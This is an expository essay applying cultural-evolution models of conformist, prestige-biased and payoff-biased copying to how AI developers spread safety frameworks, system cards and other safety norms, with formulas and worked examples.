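# Transmission biases in the spread of safety norms among AI developers

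## AI developers, their safety practices and the idea of cultural transmission

A transmission bias is a tendency to copy some practices or people more than chance would produce. The term comes from the study of cultural evolution, or how customs, techniques and beliefs pass between people and why some become common while others die out. Most of that research concerns individuals, but the same questions apply to companies, including those that train general-purpose AI models, which can write, program, answer questions and do many other tasks. Within a few years, many of these companies have adopted similar safety practices, often under similar names. Some may have reached the same conclusions separately, but there was probably a good deal of copying too. The kind of copying matters, since a practice can spread because it works or merely because it is popular.

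### The developers and why they watch one another

Eleven of these companies, or developers, come up often. Anthropic makes the Claude models, OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes Gemini. Meta, which owns Facebook, also trains models, as does xAI, Elon Musk's company, whose chatbot is Grok. xAI became SpaceXAI in July 2026, five months after merging with the rocket company SpaceX (Moon, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, 2026), but most writing on its safety practices still uses the older name. Microsoft and Amazon train models, rent computing power to other developers, and have each invested in a competitor, Microsoft in OpenAI and Amazon in Anthropic. Mistral, in France, is the leading European developer. The Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba, whose cloud division makes the Qwen models, and Z.ai, listed in older documents as Zhipu AI.

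The most obvious reason for these companies to watch one another is money. A developer that holds a model back for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious competitor, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence by more than a hundred experts. The commercial cost of a safety practice therefore depends on who else has adopted it. A developer that tests for an extra month loses little market share if everyone else does the same, but possibly a lot if no one else does.

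Developers have written this reasoning into their public positions. Within days of each other, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing the development of the most advanced models, though no company offered to go first. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment by a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, the conditions were that several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time, on identical terms that outsiders could verify.

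The Future of Life Institute's index makes it easier for developers to observe one another by comparing the practices of nine of them, though not Microsoft or Amazon. The institute says it wants the comparison to create "reputational pressure" against commercial incentives that may favor profits over safety. Employees also carry knowledge between companies. Jacob Coxon, for example, worked at OpenAI before Anthropic, and resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about the industry's conduct.

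One developer's practices could also become rules for the whole industry. In the same month, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers and investment firms regulate themselves. The three companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to unnamed sources in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, had just accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez's complaint was about who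 writes the guardrails and whose interests they protect, not about guardrails as such. A smaller company with that worry has good reason to study what the larger ones do.

### Frontier safety frameworks, model cards and red-teaming

A safety practice is anything a developer does or publishes to reduce harm from its models. One of the most elaborate is the frontier safety framework, a published policy for testing the developer's most capable models for severe risks and responding to the results. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) counts twelve developers with such a policy, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon. Most of these policies centre on a promise to apply certain safeguards before going further if a model turns out to have a certain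 dangerous ability. Anthropic's framework, the responsible scaling policy (RSP), was the first to appear. One threshold in its May 2025 version is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reaches this threshold needs tighter security against theft and tighter controls on what users can get out of it. Anthropic has revised the policy repeatedly since then, and the latest version listed in METR's index of such documents, *Published company policies*, is 3.4.

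A framework sets out what a developer intends to do with its models in general, while a model card is a short document on one model's intended use, performance and limits. For their leading models, developers publish a longer version, usually called a system card, that covers how they trained the model and what the tests before release found. Bengio and colleagues describe publishing such a card as common practice. Anthropic, for instance, released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025 with a system card. According to METR's summary, the company's tests of that model for biological risk included trials of how much access to the model helped novices, an assessment of how well the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and standard questions about laboratory biology. Readers can learn a good deal from such results, but the developer chose the tests, ran many of them and wrote up the outcome.

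Red-teaming is an attempt, by staff or outsiders, to make a model fail or cause harm so that the developer can fix the fault before somebody exploits it. An ordinary benchmark puts the same fixed questions to every model, whereas red-teamers can change their approach when an attack fails, as a real attacker would. Many of these attacks are jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to do what its safety training or filters should prevent. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a red-teaming exercise that FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, carried out in July 2026. Its researchers attacked four leading models under identical conditions to find out how much an attacker would have to spend before a model reliably helped with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. The safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's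 Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under 300 dollars.

A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one. Bengio and colleagues note that red teams often miss faults, especially when they have little time or limited access to the model, and that results can depend on who the testers are, what instructions they receive and how many rounds they get. Two developers can therefore both truthfully say they red-team their models while doing very different amounts of work.

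### When a practice becomes a norm

A safety norm is a safety practice that developers expect of one another and are criticised for omitting. A practice can be common without being a norm. Most developers train their models on similar chips, for example, but nobody would think worse of a developer that used different ones. The way to tell whether a safety practice is a norm is therefore to look at how people react when a developer omits it.

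Developers that have not published a full frontier safety framework are criticised for it. The Future of Life Institute tells DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Mistral, each by name, to publish one. Some developers had also promised to do so. Sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined them later. Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) were among the signatories, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed both among the companies that had yet to publish a framework. Critics can therefore reproach these two for breaking their word. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign, so critics can reproach them only for failing to do what others do, which is closer to enforcing a norm in the pure sense.

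The Seoul signatures are probably better evidence than the criticism just described, because the definition concerns what developers expect of one another. Each of the sixteen companies that signed at least knows what the other fifteen have agreed to. The criticism comes from a nonprofit organisation that wants all developers to behave more strictly.

Outsiders can still do a lot to turn a practice into an expectation. Along with its test results, FAR.AI published a minimal standard for safeguards, built entirely from defences that some developers already use in their products. A developer that lacks one of these defences will find it hard to argue that it is impractical when a competitor already uses it.

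California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers of frontier models to write, publish and comply with a framework. A company under that duty may publish because its peers expect it to, because the state can punish it, or for both reasons, and an outsider cannot tell which. Regulation and publication habits also differ by country. The Future of Life Institute attributes the ratings of Alibaba and Z.ai largely to Chinese regulation, and it briefed its reviewers on Chinese law so that they would not judge Chinese companies by American and European habits of voluntary publication.

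### Cultural evolution and three ways of copying

The theory of cultural evolution offers a vocabulary for explaining how a practice gets from one company to the next. In a community garden where twenty people grow tomatoes, for example, some might tie the plants to canes, some train them up strings and some let them sprawl. Newcomers seldom work out a method from nothing; they look at the neighbouring plots and ask questions. As people join, leave and change their minds over the years, one method may come to fill most of the garden while another disappears, without anybody having planned it. In the terms of the theory, the methods vary, gardeners learn them from one another, and they pass on some methods more often than others, so the mix changes.

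"Evolution" in this sense does not imply progress. Some nineteenth-century writers ranked whole societies on a single scale from primitive to advanced, but later anthropologists abandoned the scheme. A way of growing tomatoes can spread through a garden even if it gives a poorer crop than the one it replaced, perhaps because it is easier to see from the path. The theory requires only that people learn from one another selectively, whether or not genes are involved.

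Transmission biases are the forms this selectivity takes, and three of them matter here. In conformist transmission, a newcomer to the garden is more likely to adopt the most common method than if they copied a neighbour at random. In prestige-biased transmission, the newcomer copies the gardener whom others defer to and ask for advice. In payoff-biased transmission, the newcomer copies whoever seems to be getting the best crop.

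All three biases can lead people to copy the same gardener. The gardener with the best tomatoes may well be the one everybody consults, and so many people may already have copied the method that most gardeners use it. Someone who sees only that canes have spread cannot tell which bias was responsible.

A developer deciding whether to publish a framework is in a comparable position. It may publish because most of its peers have, because a developer that others admire has, or because developers with frameworks seem to fare better with customers and officials. It may also publish without copying anyone, perhaps because its own researchers found something alarming in a test or its lawyers read Senate Bill 53. A company's learning is also more complicated than a gardener's, since founders, engineers, lawyers and investors may each favour the same policy for a different reason. Treating the developer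 as a single unit that copies and gets copied is a simplification, but it is workable because frameworks and system cards are published under the company's name.

One open question is which of the three biases, if any, affect how a safety practice spreads among AI developers. No known study measures all three in this group, so any answer has to extrapolate from findings about individuals and other kinds of firm to a small number of unusual companies, and each step of that inference may fail.

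Safety practices may spread among developers without changing their conduct. A developer can copy a document far more easily than the tests, staff and delayed releases needed to support it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all published fuller frameworks, yet the Future of Life Institute found that all four had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger line. Some of them cited what competitors were doing. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios interpreted the finding as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had put anything durable in its place. That may be too gloomy, since a developer can give up one promise and still test its models more thoroughly than before. But outside checks on whether developers follow their own frameworks are still few, as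 Bengio and colleagues observe, and there is no standard external audit to show which developers have changed more than their documents.

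## What a transmission bias is and how one could be detected

### Biased and unbiased copying

A transmission bias systematically raises or lowers a learner's chance of acquiring a practice, compared with copying somebody at random. If 30 per cent of a population has a practice, a learner who copies at random has a 30 per cent chance of acquiring it, so on average unbiased copying leaves the practice as common as it was. The standard treatment of transmission biases is Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's 1985 book, *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*.

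Henrich (2001), in *Cultural Transmission and the Diffusion of Innovations*, sorts the biases by what the learner responds to. A direct bias, now usually called a content bias, is a response to the practice itself. For instance, cooking oil catches on in remote villages that no advertiser reaches because people like something about it. Conformist transmission is a response to how many people already have the practice. Prestige bias is a response to the source. Henrich's example is Americans who would shave their heads because the basketball player Michael Jordan did, although shaving his head probably didn't make Jordan a better player.

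Payoff-biased transmission does not fit neatly into this scheme. People may copy a fishing net because its users catch more fish, or they may copy everything a successful fisherman does. Henrich groups success with prestige. *Cultural selection and biased transformation* (Mesoudi, 2020) counts copying successful people as a source bias and preferring effective tools as a content bias. Copying a safety practice because its users appear to do better is closer to preferring an effective tool.

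One formula from Henrich covers most of these cases. Let q be the share of the population that has the practice now, and q′ the share one period later. Then

q′ = q + q(1 − q)B

where B, a number between −1 and 1, is the combined strength of the biases for or against the practice. The term q(1 − q) reflects the fact that copying needs both somebody who has the practice and somebody who lacks it. When B is zero, copying is unbiased and the expected share does not move. If 3 of 12 companies have a practice and B is 0.2, the expected share rises from 25 per cent to just under 29 per cent in one period, a gain of less than half a company.

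"Bias" here means a departure from random copying, not an error. Smaldino, Aplin and Farine (2018) point out in *Sigmoidal Acquisition Curves Are Good Indicators of Conformist Transmission* that copying the majority can be sensible where conditions vary from place to place and local knowledge is hard to acquire. Biased copying can also go wrong. Henrich cites a study of small farmers in the Netherlands who copied the methods of prestigious large farmers even where those methods plainly did not suit a small farm. A developer that published a framework out of prestige bias may therefore have been right or wrong to do so.

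### Twelve documents in one month

Suppose that twelve developers each publish a "shutdown plan" in June of the same year, describing how they would withdraw a dangerous model from use. The timing suggests that they were responding to the same event rather than copying one another, because a company that first saw a competitor's plan on 3 June would have had to draft, argue over and approve its own within four weeks.

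The event could be a new law that requires developers to publish a plan. Brahm, Loch and Poblete (2025), in *Overshooting of (Useful) Cultural Practices*, count a practice as culturally transmitted only if people acquire it by learning from others, which excludes anything that an authority or a contract imposes. By that definition, plans required by law are not culturally transmitted, however similar the twelve plans are. Researchers can check this explanation by looking at developers the law doesn't cover. If some of them also published a plan, legal compulsion cannot be the whole explanation.

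A deadline that the companies accepted voluntarily, say at a summit the previous autumn, is harder to deal with. It explains why the plans came out in June but not why twelve companies agreed to write them. Any copying would have happened in the autumn, when each company decided whether to sign, and it could easily have been biased, since a company may sign because eleven others are about to. The publication dates would therefore be almost useless for detecting copying. It would be more useful to know the order in which companies agreed to sign and which companies, if any, refused.

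The companies might also have had the same idea independently, perhaps because all had seen the same alarming behaviour in their own tests that spring. Plans developed independently usually differ in detail, so identical section headings in the same order would suggest copying. A shared mistake would be stronger evidence, because there are so many possible mistakes that companies working separately would be unlikely to make the same one. Even then, all twelve may have used a template from the same outside adviser without reading each other's plans.

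Practices may also spread when employees change jobs. An engineer who wrote the plan at one company may join a second and write much the same plan there, even though the second company never chose to imitate the first. *Interorganizational Imitation* (Haunschild, 1993) argues that something similar happens when managers sit on another firm's board, where they see its acquisitions up close and take them as a model. A little contact of this kind can have a large effect. Mesoudi simulated three groups of ten people who tended to copy the most successful member of their own group. Without contact the groups settled on different practices, but when a few people moved between groups, all three ended up with the best one. Whether job moves amount to a transmission bias depends on whom companies recruit. If they hire mainly from the developer they most admire, its practices will spread faster than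 anyone else's, much as they would under deliberate prestige-biased copying.

According to *What makes inventions become traditions* (2022), researchers who study traditions ask for evidence that individuals exposed to a practice adopt it more often than individuals who are not. That test is difficult to run on a public document because every developer can read it the day it appears, so there is no unexposed group for comparison. It would suit practices that companies keep private, such as some red-teaming methods, which a competitor can learn only from a partner or a new employee. Even then, a positive result would show only that companies copied the practice, and the copying might still have been random rather than biased.

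### Firms as learners

Cultural evolution theory began with individuals, who can watch and imitate a neighbour. In a company, several people shape a policy, and each may be copying someone different.

Brahm and Poblete (2022), in *Cultural Evolution Theory and Organizations*, still argue for applying the theory to organisations. They argue that researchers can fully explain a feature of organisations only if they know why it exists as well as how it works, and that cultural evolution theory has already answered questions about the origins of religion, technology and large-scale cooperation. The theory offers formal models of how traits pass from one learner to the next and statistical tools for tracing change over long periods. They apply these to the origin of productive organisations such as firms, partnerships and guilds.

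That is an argument that the theory is useful for studying firms, which is a weaker claim than saying that a firm learns the way a person does. In several of the formal models, the learners are people within the firm. In Brahm and Poblete (2024), *Organizational Culture, Adaptation, and Performance*, they are members of an organisation who choose between innovating and following tradition. In Brahm, Loch and Poblete's model, they are employees who adopt a practice partly for its productivity and partly for the status it brings.

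In other models the firm is the unit, and Brahm and colleagues review two of them. In a simulation by Freek Vermeulen, a harmful practice can persist in an industry if firms associate it with good performance, if nobody can be sure what causes what, and if it spreads faster than it ruins the firms that adopt it. Eric Abrahamson and Lori Rosenkopf modelled bandwagons, in which the pressure to adopt a practice grows with the number of adopters until even firms that lose from the practice adopt it. Both models work without an account of what happens inside the firm. They require only the assumption that a firm's chance of adopting a practice depends on what other firms do, and that assumption can be tested.

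### How companies chose an investment bank

Haunschild and Miner (1997), in *Modes of interorganizational imitation*, tested for three kinds of imitation in how companies chose investment banks to advise them on acquisitions, using data on 539 acquisitions between 1988 and 1993. Frequency imitation is copying very common practices, which here means using a bank that many other firms use. Trait imitation is copying organisations that have certain features. Outcome imitation is copying a practice because of its apparent effect on others. According to *Corporations Learn from Each Other* (1997), a Stanford Graduate School of Business press release on the study, the outcome was the premium associated with a bank's deals, which is the amount the buyer paid above the target's market price. Buyers generally want a low premium.

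All three kinds of imitation occurred, each independently of the others, but outcome imitation appeared only when the outcomes were highly salient. Companies favoured banks with a conspicuous record of low premiums, but some chose banks associated with high premiums. Haunschild attributed this to those banks being well known and successful.

Haunschild and Miner also examined the effect of uncertainty, for example when the target was hard to value or the bank's skill was hard to judge. Uncertainty increased frequency imitation. Its effect on trait and outcome imitation is less clear because accounts of the study differ. According to the published abstract, uncertainty increased only some trait and outcome imitation. The working paper, *Modes of Interorganizational Imitation* (Haunschild 1996), reports an increase in some trait imitation but none in outcome imitation. The Stanford release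 reports that uncertainty even weakened companies' ability to learn from outcomes. At a minimum, uncertain companies relied more on what was common and did not consistently rely more on results.

The three modes resemble conformist, prestige-biased and payoff-biased transmission but do not match them exactly. A company that picked another company at random and hired its bank would be more likely to hire a common bank than a rare one, because more companies use it. Transmission is conformist only if companies choose the common bank more often than this random copying would produce. Frequency imitation as Haunschild and Miner define it is therefore compatible with conformity but does not establish it.

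Trait imitation is broader than prestige bias because firms can choose whom to copy by any trait. *Follow the leader (or not)*, a later study of which firms others copy, cites earlier research identifying large size, high status and high performance as such traits. Of these, only status is clearly prestige. Large firms may be copied simply because they are easier to see, and copying a firm for its high performance comes close to payoff bias. Outcome imitation and payoff-biased transmission match best, since in both the learner looks at how the practice turned out for those who used it.

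If AI developers behave like these buyers, they probably copy what is common more than what works, because it is hard to know whether a safety policy has worked. Companies can measure a premium, but the benefit of a good framework is a disaster that does not happen, and a bad framework may look just as successful for years. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because choosing a bank is a routine decision that binds a company for one deal, while a framework is a public promise about all its leading models.

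### Copied or rebuilt

According to cultural attraction theory, "copying" may be the wrong word, because people seldom reproduce a practice faithfully. They rebuild it from what they remember, already know and find appealing. If most of them change it in the same way, it will converge on a common form, called an attractor, without anyone having preferred one version over another. Mesoudi, who calls this process biased transformation, gives the example of bloodletting, which arose as a medical treatment in many separate societies. In laboratory experiments, accounts of accidental cuts sometimes turned into stories about bloodletting as people passed them on.

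The same could happen to safety policies. When four leading developers weakened or dropped their pledges to pause, one may have moved first and the others followed. Or the lawyers and executives at each company may have independently decided to cut an expensive promise for the same reason. Some of the companies cited competitors, but that doesn't settle the question, because a company can also cite a competitor to justify what it already wanted to do.

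Mesoudi replies that selective copying and rebuilding can occur together, and that one can seldom tell from the result alone which caused it. In one simulation, each person had a trait valued from 0 to 100, and everybody started near 10. In some runs, people tended to copy whoever had the highest value. In others, they copied at random and then altered the trait, more often upwards than downwards. Both populations reached the top of the scale. Selective copying worked faster in large populations, which contain more variety to choose from, but population size did not affect rebuilding. If the same is true of companies, an industry of a dozen developers has little variety to select from, and rebuilding may matter more there than in a large society.

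In *Cultural Selection*, Lewens (2024) also treats the two approaches as complementary and adds a role for deliberate reasoning. For example, Tukanoan people in Amazonia have a method for turning poisonous manioc tubers into safe bread, and Lewens argues that blind imitation can't explain how anyone first arrived at it. The point applies at least as strongly to a safety policy, because the people who write it are paid to think about it.

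Researchers can sometimes use a detailed history to distinguish copying from rebuilding. Mesoudi describes a study of the sound holes in violins and their predecessors, which changed from circles in the tenth century to f-shapes in the eighteenth. The changes in each generation were small enough to be accidents of manufacture, and makers seem to have copied the instruments that happened to sound better. Two nineteenth-century makers who redesigned the violin on scientific principles made worse instruments. Researchers could also examine successive versions of safety frameworks. If companies tend to change a clause in the same direction before any competitor has done so, rebuilding is the better explanation. Changes that regularly follow a competitor's and repeat its wording suggest copying.

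### What an adoption curve can reveal

Often the only record is a count of adopters over time, and Henrich tried to infer the kind of learning from that count. The cumulative number of adopters of a new practice usually follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Hybrid corn took nine years to reach 20 per cent of the farmers in two Iowa communities and six more to reach 99 per cent.

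Henrich asked what adoption curve would result if farmers relied only on their own trials. Each farmer tries the new seed on a small patch and switches if it beats the old one by a clear enough margin. If q is the share of farmers who have adopted, P is the chance that a trial convincingly favours the new seed, and L is the chance that it is inconclusive, then q grows in each period by P − q(1 − L). Growth is fastest at the outset, when q is zero, and slows as adopters accumulate, so the curve is shaped like a letter r. Under biased copying, q grows by q(1 − q)B, where B is the strength of the bias. Growth is then very slow when there are few adopters to copy, fastest when half the population has adopted, and very slow again near the end, which produces an S-shaped curve.

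When Henrich combined the two models, they produced an S-curve only if biased copying was the stronger force. The literature on the spread of innovations, which ran to more than 3,000 studies, contained far more S-curves than r-curves. One exception was the antibiotic tetracycline. Its use followed an r-curve among doctors with few ties to colleagues, as the theory predicts for people with nobody to copy. Henrich concluded that new practices spread mostly through biased copying and only secondarily through people's own weighing of costs and benefits.

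The inference has weakened since. Henrich already acknowledged that random copying in a small group can by chance spread a practice to everyone along an S-curve, and that individual learning can produce an S if people differ in their caution in particular ways. Mesoudi now considers the curve's shape an unreliable guide, because rebuilding also generates an S when some people do it more strongly than others. *Equifinality in empirical studies of cultural transmission* (2018) discusses S-curves as a case of equifinality, in which different processes lead to the same end state. Even a perfect S would not show which bias was at work, because B is a single number and the curve would be consistent with prestige, content or a mixture of both.

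To look for conformity in particular, researchers use a different graph, which plots the chance that an individual adopts a practice against how common the practice already is. Random copying gives a straight line, while conformity gives another S-shaped curve, because learners adopt rare practices less often than their share would suggest and common ones more often. Acerbi and van Leeuwen (2017), in *Bugs and features*, defended computer models that produced this second type of S-curve even though nobody in the population was a conformist. In one model, individuals copied at random, but only from a small fixed group, which might stand for experts or elders. Chance soon makes a small group unanimous, and from then on everybody copies the group's choice, often at a rate well above its share in the whole population.

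Smaldino and colleagues think the danger is exaggerated. They examined another of the models, in which everyone in a simulation prefers the same one of two practices. They found that its S came from pooling simulations with opposite preferences, which joined two straight lines of different slopes. Acerbi and van Leeuwen answered that they had pooled the runs on purpose, because researchers pool data from real experiments in the same way. Smaldino and colleagues accept that the small-group model yields a false S in populations of 100 or fewer with no more than five individuals to copy, but they expect researchers to notice when a whole population is copying so few.

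AI developers fall within that exception, because there are about a dozen of them and they may take their lead from two or three. Suppose nine of twelve have adopted a practice, including three that all the others watch. A newcomer that copies one of those three is certain to adopt it, compared with a 75 per cent chance if it copied one of the twelve at random. On the graph this looks like conformity, but it is closer to prestige bias.

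### Evidence that would separate the biases

A dozen adopters would be too few even without that complication. Suppose conformist newcomers adopt a practice 85 per cent of the time when 75 per cent of companies already have it. Distinguishing this from random copying, which would give 75 per cent, takes about 130 independent decisions by the usual statistical standards (a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference). Haunschild and Miner studied 539 acquisitions. The AI industry provides about twelve first adoptions of any given practice, all at different points in its spread, and the companies watch one another, so their decisions are not independent.

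Chance also has a large effect in a group this small. If twelve companies copied one another at random until they all agreed, a practice that began at three of them would spread to all twelve a quarter of the time. This is because random copying keeps the expected share at 25 per cent, and the process can end only with all of the companies using the practice or none of them.

More detail about each decision would help more than a better-fitting curve. Refusals matter as much as adoptions, because a bias is a difference in the chance of adopting, and a list of adopters omits developers that considered the practice and declined. Researchers could also count each commitment in a framework as a separate decision. Thirty commitments at twelve developers would give 360 decisions, though developers probably copy many commitments in bundles, so fewer of those decisions would be independent.

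To test for prestige bias, researchers would need to measure which developers the others defer to before the practice spreads. Otherwise they might call a developer prestigious just because others copied it. Cases where a developer copied a practice that didn't suit it would be especially informative, as with the Dutch farmers. If a small developer's policy assigns duties to a department it does not have, the developer probably copied the policy from elsewhere rather than writing it to solve a problem of its own. If payoff bias is at work, adoption should rise after adopters gain something visible, such as a large government contract, and fall after they suffer for the practice.

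The most useful cases would be those in which the biases favour different choices. Henrich recommends looking for practices that people's own trials favour but transmission biases oppose, such as boiling drinking water when only low-status people have begun to do it. The equivalent among developers would be a safeguard that clearly works but that only companies nobody admires use. If the leading developers adopted it, payoff bias or their own testing would be a better explanation than prestige or conformity.

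Clustering can also be evidence of a transmission bias. In rural Korea, the government promoted several methods of contraception equally, but researchers found "pill villages", "IUD villages" and even "vasectomy villages". Henrich reads this as a sign of conformity, because without it each village should have used a mix of methods, or all the villages should have settled on the best one. American and Chinese developers also form clusters with different publication habits, but this is weaker evidence of conformity because they live under different laws, while the Korean villages all had the same campaign.

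No known study has assembled evidence of this kind for AI developers. Outsiders could collect some of it, because the frameworks are public and many exist in several dated versions. Developers' reasons for adopting them are harder to establish, because researchers would need drafts, minutes or interviews with the people who made the decisions.

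## Conformist transmission, or copying the majority

In conformist transmission, a company copies the majority more often than it would if it copied other companies at random. This can help a common practice spread and hold back a rare one.

### A model of conformity

Boyd and Richerson's model fits on one line:

p′ = p + D p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

Here p is the share of developers that have a practice now, and p′ is the expected share after one round of copying. D is the strength of conformity, from 0 for random copying to 1 for strong conformity. The product p(1 − p) plays the same part as q(1 − q) in Henrich's formula. The last factor, 2p − 1, sets the direction of change because it is negative when fewer than half have the practice and positive when more than half do.

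*Social learning may lead to population level conformity* gives a simple rule that produces this pattern. A learner looks at three randomly chosen members of the population and does what most of them do. The chance that at least two of the three have the practice is 3p² − 2p³, which is the formula with D = 1. If half the learners used this rule and the other half copied one member at random, D would be 0.5.

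If D is 0.5 and three of twelve developers have a practice, its expected share falls from 25 per cent to 20.3 per cent in one round. If nine have it, the share rises from 75 per cent to 79.7 per cent. Each shift equals just over half a company, but after five rounds, leaving chance aside, the rare practice falls to about 4 per cent and the common one rises to about 96 per cent.

Conformity alone therefore cannot spread a new practice, because every new practice starts out rare. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in 2023. In a group of twelve developers, its adoption share would have been 8.3 per cent, and conformity with D = 0.5 would have cut that to an expected 5.2 per cent. Yet eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI. Something else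 must have driven early adoption, though conformity may have helped with later adoption.

In Henrich's formula, conformity contributes D(2p − 1) to B, the combined strength of the biases. If D is 0.5, the other biases must add more than 0.42 to B before a practice with one adopter in twelve can be expected to spread. With three adopters, they must add more than 0.25. With six, any amount above zero is enough, and with more than six, conformity also favors the practice.

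Conformity can also entrench the absence of a practice. If nine of twelve developers never let outsiders check whether they follow their own frameworks, a developer that copies the majority won't either, even if nobody opposes outside checks. The effect may be weaker than for a published document, because a company can easily overlook what its competitors are not doing.

A minority practice could still spread by conformity in two situations. First, a developer may pay attention to only some of the others. If three of twelve developers have a practice and a newcomer watches only five, including those three, it sees a majority of 60 per cent. Second, there may be more than two options. *Polychotomous traits and evolution under conformity* finds that, in this case, when learners observe three others, the version that is most common at the start takes over and the rest vanish. If five developers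 publish short frameworks, four publish long ones and three publish none, short frameworks would be expected to take over even though most developers did not start with them.

### Experiments on conformity in people

Efferson and colleagues (2008), in *Conformists and mavericks*, ran an experiment to separate conformity from ordinary copying. Players chose repeatedly between two technologies with random payoffs, one of which paid more on average. Some players saw what they earned after each choice, while others saw only how many of the first group had picked each technology. Some of this second group behaved as the conformist model predicts, choosing the majority's technology more often than the majority's share of the first group. The rest, the "mavericks", did not respond to the numbers.

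The conformists earned far more than the mavericks, but their success depended on watching people who had direct feedback on which technology paid more. AI developers deciding how to prevent a rare catastrophe can watch few people with that kind of feedback. The experiment is therefore better evidence that some people conform than that conforming would help a developer.

*The evolutionary basis of human social learning* (Morgan et al., 2012) used several computer tasks to test nine hypotheses about when people use information from others. Participants used it more when the others agreed with one another, when the task was hard and when they were unsure of their own answers. *The When and Who of Social Learning and Conformist Transmission* (Muthukrishna, Morgan and Henrich, 2016) varied the number of options and found that people conformed more when there were more options. A developer writing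 a framework has hundreds of possible clauses and little feedback on any of them. If companies behaved like these participants, they would be strongly inclined to copy the majority.

*Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors* (Manning, Thompson and Morgan, 2024) reviews other results, which are mixed. Eriksson and Coultas found no conformist transmission in adults. Morgan, Laland and Harris found that children of three and four went against the majority unless it was unanimous, while seven-year-olds conformed strongly. Van Leeuwen and colleagues found that the tendency to conform became significant only in the early teens. *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures* questions whether there is strong evidence for conformist transmission at all, since much of the research relied on ambiguous S-shaped curves.

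None of these experiments involved companies, and Haunschild and Miner's study of investment banks did not separate conformity from random copying. A researcher would need about 640 independent decisions by developers to distinguish the 79.7 per cent in the worked example from the 75 per cent expected under random copying.

### Whether conformity keeps a practice alive

Conformity has long been a popular explanation for why groups keep their own customs even when they live side by side. Manning and colleagues tested that explanation with a mathematical model in which everyone chooses a value on a scale, such as how much to give to a common project, and tries to match the group's average. Nobody sees the average exactly, so each person combines a few observations with a prior leaning that everyone shares. Each round of copying pulls the average slightly towards this leaning, until the group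 settles there regardless of where it began.

Adding payoff-biased transmission changes where the group settles. Let u_p be the value people lean towards and u_f the value that pays best. The group then ends up at

u = u_p + (u_f − u_p) × F / (F + L)

where F is the pull of the payoffs and L the pull of the shared leaning. If people lean towards 20, the best value is 80 and payoffs pull three times as hard as the leaning, the group settles at 65. The starting value does not appear in the formula, so two groups in the same circumstances end up alike, whatever their traditions were.

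Lasting arbitrary differences between groups appeared only when Manning and colleagues added norm reinforcement, meaning that people who follow their group's norms do better than people who don't. Deviants may do worse because others punish them or because they find it harder to cooperate. In the model, people did best if their behaviour was typical of their own group and set them apart from other groups. The groups diverged and kept separate traditions indefinitely, unless the shared leaning was strong enough to draw them back together.

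If all developers are biased against expensive promises, copying the majority may not protect a high standard for long. The simpler model gives the same result. With nine of twelve developers keeping a promise and D at 0.5, a bias against the promise stronger than 0.25 would turn the expected growth in the number keeping it into a decline. A bias stronger than 0.5 could erode even a promise that nearly every developer keeps. Criticism of companies that break the promise might maintain the standard where conformity could not.

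However, Manning and colleagues modelled the reinforcement of signs of membership, such as an accent or a style of dress. Where a norm has a practical purpose, they expect groups to settle on a compromise between what works and what people lean towards. Safety practices officially have a practical purpose, but they would be more like an accent if developers used them mainly to show that they belonged among the careful companies.

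### Rational herding and conditional cooperation

Companies can follow one another closely without being conformists. In rational herding, a company treats other companies' choices as evidence about which choice is good. Suppose a new safeguard has a 50 per cent chance of working, and each developer runs a private test that gives the right answer 70 per cent of the time. The first two developers get good results and adopt the safeguard. The third gets a bad result. Two good results and one bad one still leave a 70 per cent chance that the safeguard works, so the third developer sensibly ignores its own test and adopts. Every later developer does the same, and none of these adoptions adds information about whether the safeguard works.

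If the safeguard is useless, there is a 9 per cent chance that the first two tests will both be wrong and start this chain. The whole industry would then adopt a useless safeguard even though every company had reasoned correctly.

Herding can look like extreme conformity. If twelve developers had judged the safeguard independently and nine had favoured it, a newcomer could be more than 99 per cent sure that it worked, and would adopt it far more often than the 75 per cent expected under random copying. Herding and conformity lead to different behaviour when the majority's choice carries no information about whether the safeguard works. If the nine had adopted it only because a law required them to, a conformist company outside the law's reach would still copy them, but a herding company would have no reason to.

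In conditional cooperation, a company acts only if others do, because the benefit depends on their acting too. Suppose each of twelve developers loses 3 units by delaying a month for extra tests, and gains 5 units if all twelve delay but nothing if even one does not, because a malicious user could turn to that developer's model. A developer that delays alone loses 3 units, while one that joins the other eleven gains a net 2. A conformist might delay once seven developers had, but a conditional cooperator would wait until it could count on all the others.

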